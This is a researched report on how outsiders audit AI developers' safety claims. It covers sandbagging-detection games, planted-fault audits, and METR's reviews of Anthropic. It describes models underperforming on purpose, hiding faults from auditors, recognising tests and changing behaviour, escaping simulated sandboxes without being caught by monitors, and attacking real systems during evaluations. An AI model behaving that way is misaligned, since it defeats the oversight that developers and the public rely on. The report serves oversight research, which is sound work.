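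In the second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and its score rose to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

For some risk claims, an assessor doesn't need to know why a model did badly on earlier tests. If a developer says its model can't guide a biology graduate through making a virus, the assessor only needs to know what the model can do, and permission to train the model helps a lot in finding that out. An assessor who wants to know whether the model is deceptive still needs to find out why it did badly.

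Taylor and colleagues caution that a test with one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice round, can't establish a detection rate. After revealing the answers, they looked for other techniques and found no strong evidence that any would have won the game.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer, but nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble accidental ones. Some features of planted faults make them easier to find. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, while an accidental fault may be spread more widely. Their best tool, plain-text completion, found up to 87% of the faults that models had learned from documents, probably partly because it resembles that training.

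Other features make planted faults harder to find. Researchers trained most of these models to resist questioning, which a model with an accidental fault would not necessarily do. In the sandbagging game, one team built the models to defeat the other. Taylor and colleagues think this represents a malicious developer trying to fool its evaluators, and that models that began sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch. A model that reasoned about how to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt and become harder to catch.

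The detection rate depends heavily on how the faults were planted. Across all the tools in *AuditBench*, agents found 51% of faults in the easiest group of models and 22% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 faults. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future frontier model, so an assessor can't apply a detection rate from these experiments to a real audit. The chance of catching a false claim, q in the earlier game-theory calculations, remains unknown for AI audits.

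Most of this evidence also comes from Anthropic or people working with it, so a developer has supplied much of what is known about how well auditors can check developers. Outsiders can repeat some of these tests because Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and agent, and Taylor and colleagues released the models from the sandbagging game.

### When the model recognises the test

More access can't guarantee that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports the details in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

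A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and even a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. But some models do change their behavior. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

Models can also suspect that they are being tested without mentioning it. Anthropic used its tool for turning internal activity into English on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. It found signs that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't confirm these figures directly, because nobody can observe what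 a model believes. But the signs became less common when they rewrote tests to be more realistic, as one would expect if the tool were measuring something real.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of situations of a certain kind, but never when it suspected a test. If it never suspected one, it would get through 200 test runs without misbehaving with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence of safety. If it suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only eight would count, and the chance of a clean record would be 0.95⁸, or 66%. Someone who began with even odds that the model was safe would then end with odds of about 3 to 2 in favor of safety. Running more tests of the same kind would add evidence only slowly, and would add none if the model also suspected a test in the remaining 4% without saying so.

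The developer has the same problem. It may have the weights, the training data and every test log, but none of these shows what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected it was being tested. So a developer can honestly publish everything it knows and still be unable to support a claim that its model behaves safely in use. This uncertainty, which an outside assessor would share, is a reason for the developer to make a weaker claim. An assessor who has seen the test logs can say whether it did.

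Tests can refute a reassuring claim more convincingly than they can confirm one, because bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to think that nothing is real.

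An assessor can check some risk claims, such as whether a company finished its tests on time or where a filter was running, even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. That possibility does affect claims about capability, since a model could underperform on purpose, though the sandbagging results suggest that training can recover some hidden ability. It most affects claims about a model's motives and conduct, and any overall risk rating based on them.

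Records of real use partly avoid the problem, because models rarely seem to treat real use as a test. But an unreleased model has no record of public use, and the situations that matter most for catastrophic risk may never have come up. Assessors can also learn less from the records as models become able to solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. In AISI's tests of mathematics without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

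AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, restricted environments meant to contain them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

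## How published AI safety claims compare with what outsiders could establish

Most people who examine developers' safety claims have less access than the auditors in those experiments did. They read what companies publish and sometimes test the products on public sale. Researchers working this way have compared companies' promises with their documented conduct, graded safety reports for missing detail and, less often, repeated a published test.

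Outsiders may find a developer's safety claim false, unsupported or uncheckable. Suppose a developer says its filter blocks 99 out of 100 dangerous requests. The claim is false if the filter blocks only 60. It is unsupported if the developer never explains which requests it tried, because the published evidence then can't justify the figure. It is uncheckable if the filter protects an internal model that no outsider can use. Unsupported and uncheckable claims may still be true. Researchers who have only documents can often show that a claim is unsupported or uncheckable, but to show that it is false they need contrary evidence, which companies seldom publish about themselves.

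### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangers), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these promises.

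The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. It is hard to say, for example, what would count as "advancing privacy".

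On average, companies earned 53% of the available points. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, each earned 67%, while the ten other companies averaged 41%.

Part of the members' lead comes from the scoring itself, because forum membership could earn a company two of the four points for sharing information. But two points out of 30 are worth only 7 percentage points, and members averaged 34 percentage points more than other companies. The forum also publishes technical guidance, partly to help companies keep such commitments. Members also made up six of the first seven signatories. The other, Inflection, scored 37%, so signing early didn't guarantee a high score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business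 practices already fitted the commitments better, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, because Palantir has full marks in its tables but is listed among the zeros in its text.) The three items were secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Companies have an obvious reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and some signatories develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applies to them. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security, but they point out that for each item, at least one company showed evidence.

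### "Not done" or "not shown"

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a promise, not that they found evidence it had broken one. The companies had promised to publish information only in the commitment on public reporting. The reasons for individual scores show that a zero or a one can cover a range of situations.

| Company and promise | What the researchers found | Score |
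|---|---|---|
| Adobe: red-team its own models | It red-teams its image generator but doesn't make clear which risks it covers | 0 |
| Amazon: report on adversarial tests | It reports that it ran such tests but gives no results | 0 |
| Salesforce: reward outsiders who find flaws in its AI | It has a reward programme but doesn't specify that AI systems are included | 0 |
| Adobe: store model weights securely | Nothing relevant | 0 |
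| Anthropic: label AI-made audio and images | It makes no audio or image models, so it gets the point by default | 1 |
| Meta: protect children | It works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse | 1 |

Most published AI safety claims depend on the company's own word, but there are exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI earned a point for sharing information with government because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The evidence cited for Anthropic is the government's own account of the agreement, so that claim has support from outside the company.

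A zero is stronger evidence against a company if the company would probably have published the evidence if it had any. Suppose half of all companies have a programme to detect insider threats, but only one in ten of those describes it publicly. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that a particular company has a programme only from 50% to 47%. Companies have more reason to publicise a reward scheme for outsiders, because it can't work unless outsiders hear about it. If half of all companies have such a scheme and nine in ten of those advertise it, finding nothing lowers the chance from 50% to 9%. Half of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders, and those zeros are probably much better evidence of inaction than the zeros on weight security.

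Other research confirms that companies sometimes score zero because they have not disclosed what they do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information about their models and practices. After the researchers sent out provisional scores and invited replies, the average score rose by almost 10 points, mostly because companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The companies' practices are unlikely to have changed much in those few weeks.

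A zero can also result from researchers missing public evidence. For six of the companies, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search alongside the human team. On average, the agent found relevant material that the humans had overlooked on 13 items per company, and the humans did better than the agent on eight.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty about the White House promises to a design that included no way to monitor whether companies kept them or to tell the public. Companies could therefore declare success on their own judgement. Meta, for example, counted its public documents about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, while the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

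They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. This would change many cases from "not shown" to "shown". But a company could still write an inaccurate report, so outsiders would also need to be able to check the evidence.

### Could anyone repeat the tests?

The Transparency Index separately scores whether a company published its test results and whether outsiders could reproduce them. To get credit for reproducibility, a company has to release the code and prompts it used. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually tested their main models extensively but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the work. Only some let outsiders test a model before its release.

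No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how far to trust a score, even if the developer reported it accurately.

The average score on Stanford's transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had replaced 55 of the items and tightened others, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Companies did become less cooperative. In 2025, 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, measures how much IBM disclosed, not whether its disclosures are accurate or its models are safe.

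The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety practice itself. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies in six areas. One area, risk assessment, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly a company explains its efforts to draw out a model's full abilities, and controlled trials of whether the model helps people cause harm. It also covers outside scrutiny through independent review of the company's tests, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for finding flaws.

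Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the best grade in this area, a C+. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The institute places OpenAI narrowly ahead because the company ran a broader set of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. Readers can't tell from the grades how much each practice counted, because every expert could weight the practices differently.

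The Future of Life Institute also surveyed companies to fill gaps in the public record, and the survey now asks whether their outside evaluators have financial or governance ties to them. Five of the nine companies replied. Their answers are self-reported, and the institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor practice from poor transparency.

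The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about two months before Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters on the contractor platforms in its August risk report. An expert reading Anthropic's public documents in June would probably not have known that the filters had ever been off.

### Do the reports support their conclusions?

A developer that wants to be believed could at least publish enough about each test for a specialist to judge it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for doing this, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can score.

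Under the standard, a report should explain which threat the test relates to, how the testers graded the answers, which version of the model they used and which safeguards were switched on. It should describe how the testers tried to get the model's best performance and how human experts did on the same questions. It should state what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If some detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

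STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could describe a badly designed test perfectly and get full marks.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, and gave each company a chance to dispute the assessment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and the other seven were met by none.

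Individual tests scored well below that combined figure. One test in OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met only 8 of 22. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23, and none in Google DeepMind's met more than 5 of 19.

None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. A claim that a model cannot do something is unsupported without an account of how hard the testers tried to get it to. And if a developer never says what would have changed its conclusion, readers can't rule out that it would have called the risk acceptable whatever the score.

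Outsiders can sometimes supply missing information. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other published papers and found that the model had outscored the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model. Someone who read only Google DeepMind's report would have had little idea that the model's scores were comparable to those of experts, although the reanalysis doesn't show that anything in the report was false.

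Anthropic tested its model on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. It published no examples, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan an attack. Anthropic had a good reason not to publish the whole set, since future models might then train on it, but it could have published one question with the dangerous details removed.

Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, on models that are now well out of date, and had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their findings don't establish how good current reports are.

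### A result that changed when outsiders repeated the test

In one example, outsiders retested OpenAI's o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. In its own test, OpenAI had reported a score of 59%, the same as the older o1. A reader would naturally have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and the newer o3 scored 44%, an improvement that the easier format may have hidden.

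The retest undermined the conclusion that readers would have drawn from an apparently accurate result. The lower scores don't show that OpenAI's figures were wrong, because the two formats aren't comparable and OpenAI's version also had slightly different questions. OpenAI had openly stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. A second team that repeated OpenAI's procedure and got 59% again would have confirmed the number without discovering the problem.

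This one case can't show how often developers' results hold up. Reed and colleagues picked it to illustrate why methods matter, and a retest that confirmed a published figure would have been a much less interesting example.

Outsiders can also retest only some claims. SecureBio could run this retest because it had the questions and could use both models. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate every result, since a developer may have used private tests, an unreleased version of the model or its own software to run the model. If an outsider then gets a different score with the public version, they can't easily tell whether the developer made a mistake or tested something else.

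### Companies' conduct and their own rules

A company's publications are most damaging when they contradict each other. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several apparent cases collected by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks companies' safety policies. The group looks for violations, so its cases don't show how often companies follow their rules.

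In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. Both numbers were public, so outsiders could see the conflict without access to xAI's records. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in such a model, since it can take actions as well as answer questions. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, so it narrowly met the limit by xAI's own figures.

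A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was also about what a rule meant. In February 2026, OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity abilities "High", a level at which its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment. Late in its safety report, the company acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet this requirement. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

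More access to OpenAI's files might have shown what the company originally intended, but it would not have settled whether the model fell under the exemption. OpenAI was relying on the model's lack of long-range autonomy, which it said it had no robust way to measure, so the claim was hard to check even from inside the company.

Google's case is easier to imagine resolving. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On February 12, 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and that these had confirmed the model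 was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

Gallagher's inference is plausible, but the public record can't confirm it. Google may have tested the right model thoroughly before launch, in which case its assurance was true but the public couldn't verify it. Someone with access to Google's dated test records could have established which model it evaluated and when.

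## What assessors found when companies let them in

Someone with access to Google's dated test records could have settled the dispute over Deep Think. Since 2025, a few outsiders have had that kind of access at AI companies. Most of their published work comes from the nonprofit METR, working mainly with Anthropic. Anthropic invited the scrutiny, so these cases show what assessors can find at a fairly willing company, and they may find something different at one that has never let anyone in.

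### The 2025 pilot

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and ten weeks later it published its findings in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

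METR received the full report and a copy with Anthropic's proposed cuts. It saw a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behavior, and the evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

METR then listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. METR published this checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

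At least one answer changed after a follow-up question. Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for what it writes may stop writing down the reasoning that monitors look for, without behaving any better. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published some information about the problem in another model's system card. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had tried to mislead anyone; it was mistaken about its own training and found out because an outsider asked a specific question.

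METR had less success in guarding against deception. Anthropic let it interview employees who had not seen the official answers and asked for volunteers on its internal chat, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, allowing for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic said nobody had reported a breach of its policy on sabotage risk, and METR had only the company's word for this. Under Brundage and colleagues' levels of audit, this was a process for catching mistakes by a company that was trying to be honest.

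METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the argument. Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so any dangerous motive would have left traces. METR thought a model might both recognise a test and act on a bad motive without writing down any reasoning about either, in which case Anthropic's tests could have missed the problem. It accepted the conclusion mostly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage. METR also gave little weight to Anthropic's success in games with planted faults, including the hidden-motive test by Marks and colleagues, because those faults were broad and easy to trigger. Finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a subtle one.

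An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR raised, and some of the issues in the published version were new. The fixes improved the report, but readers of the final review learn only how many issues the draft listed and can't tell what most of them were.

### How METR judged the redactions

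Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it had cut, using four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of material it was
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether any of the missing material bore on a point where METR disagreed with the report.

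METR found the cuts fairly small. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR confirmed that the public version marked every cut, so readers had some assurance that Anthropic had not changed the text elsewhere.

Two of the cuts, on the growth in computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1, affected METR's own assessment. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details, but recommended that the report at least summarise what was missing. The public version now gives some details of the differences between the two models. It also mentions that Anthropic shared with METR an estimate of the growth in computing power, though readers still can't check that estimate.

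Because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could review the text before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for leaked secrets and leave the conclusions alone, and Anthropic made no changes. This understanding between people who trusted each other protected the conclusions, but a later management could have interpreted it differently.

### Two reviews in spring 2026

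In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted copy. This time METR published two reviews, one of the February 11 version and another of a revised version it received on March 3. It promised a further review if changes to the final public wording affected its opinion. Publishing both reviews fixed a weakness of the pilot by letting readers see what METR had thought of the report before Anthropic revised it.

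METR also brought its own evidence. The full review (METR, 2026) lists its measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete and preliminary results from several tests it had not released. Anthropic did not produce these results, so they could have contradicted its report even if everything in Anthropic's files had supported it.

The review that followed in May was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

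Much of the criticism concerned the survey of 16 employees. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. With 16 people, each answer accounts for about 6 percentage points, and a reader who had only Anthropic's summary could hardly have spotted the error. METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, which concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed it up before then.

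Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR therefore verified a developer's claim with evidence from outside the company, but some of that evidence became available only after the model's release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether the model was safe to release.

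The May review also exposed a gap in how Anthropic handles redaction. METR (2026) notes in the updated version that the report contained no specific cuts that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with Anthropic, though it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A developer can therefore keep a promise to mark every cut while leaving most of the evidence out of the report.

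### Four companies at once

Also in May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on an exercise that ran from February 16 to March 16 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm there, for instance by setting themselves up to run outside the company's control. It looked at what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

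The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, and showed it unpublished evidence about how they keep agents under control. It matters that four competitors agreed to this, because ordinary outsiders have the least chance of examining internal models. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report, and each company could approve which unpublished evidence appeared in the public one.

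A right of approval lets a company block the publication of bad news. METR limited this risk by stating generally that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had withheld no other information important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps with the problem in Dye's model, because someone who had seen the material told readers whether anything important was missing. Readers still had to trust that the statement was true and rely on METR's judgment of what was important.

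In separate exercises, outside testers also found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use internally to monitor their agents, according to METR.

### An incident that Anthropic's own search missed

In its 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers. Otherwise, a statement that the company had found nothing worrying would not be very convincing.

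On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed the three cybersecurity incidents that members of Congress later asked about, in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It went unnoticed until August, when staff gathering material to share with METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

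Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Anthropic's own staff, not METR, discovered the fourth incident. They might eventually have found it anyway, but they found it when they did because they had to assemble a set of records for someone else. So an assessor can make a developer's claims more accurate even before reading any files.

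### Two levels of access in autumn 2026

On October 20, METR published a review by Jurkovic and colleagues of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report. They call their review relatively lightweight. METR's November 5 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research drew on much deeper access.

METR's staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks comes to roughly half a year of one person's work.

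| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's argument about misalignment | How fast Anthropic's models are improving, and how much of that is due to AI |
| Evidence | The internal version of the risk report | Internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, plus about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
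| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which sounds worse than a right to redact, but the review appeared uncut. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who have read only a report have fewer secrets to reveal, so the company has less reason to cut anything. As assessors see more, how much others learn from their access depends more on the terms of publication.

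The veto may still have mattered, because the reviewers knew about it while they were writing. The published reviews also can't show how often companies use the veto, since a vetoed review would never appear.

For the November assessment, METR got test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. It also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Nobody could do this by watching product launches. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected.

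According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. It could therefore ask how Anthropic had obtained a score, but could not rerun the test to check the score. In this respect its access was narrower than in the spring, when the four companies let it test internal models.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's clearest comparison between what Anthropic told the public and what it told an assessor concerns how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet it, the models' overall capabilities must be improving, or be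 expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing research rather than, for example, extra computing power. By reporting a factor below 2, Anthropic was therefore also reporting that it had not met this threshold.

According to Brinsa, the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

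The public sentence could have been a fair report of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which is most of what a reader needs to know when an estimate is near a threshold. Suppose a company's best estimate of the factor is 1.9, and its possible errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The company can say it believes the factor is below 2, but there is a 37% chance that the factor is above 2. A reader who sees only "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine a factor of 1.5, well below the threshold.

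METR needed only the private version of the report and some arithmetic to find this difference, not eleven weeks inside the company. Testing a model could not have revealed it, because the difference was between two versions of the same document. Even a light review can therefore catch a public statement that is more confident than the company's own analysis.

METR's own estimate was also close to 2. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many capability tests. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

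Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers can at least see how much the headline figure depends on such choices, which they could not see from the sentence in Anthropic's public report.

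METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. The percentage affects what "a factor of 2" means. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then on a simple calculation AI alone has multiplied the rate by 1.8. Someone could then truthfully say that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, even though progress had doubled, mostly because of AI.

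People who know the evidence well still disagree about the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed it. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, read the public text alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already passed it. The published figures were therefore enough for a careful outsider to apply the company's own rule and reach a different answer, though Cotra still had to trust METR that the figures were right.

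### What the redactions left

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence behind them. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

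The reason for withholding this evidence is serious. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could add to the danger being assessed. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead over competitors would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was withheld for safety and how much to protect that lead.

METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a greater loss than if they covered only plain facts, such as test dates, which one honest reader could report almost as reliably as ten. Other experts might reasonably draw different conclusions from METR's, but the redactions prevent anyone from finding out. Cotra had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards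 while relying on opaque judgement.

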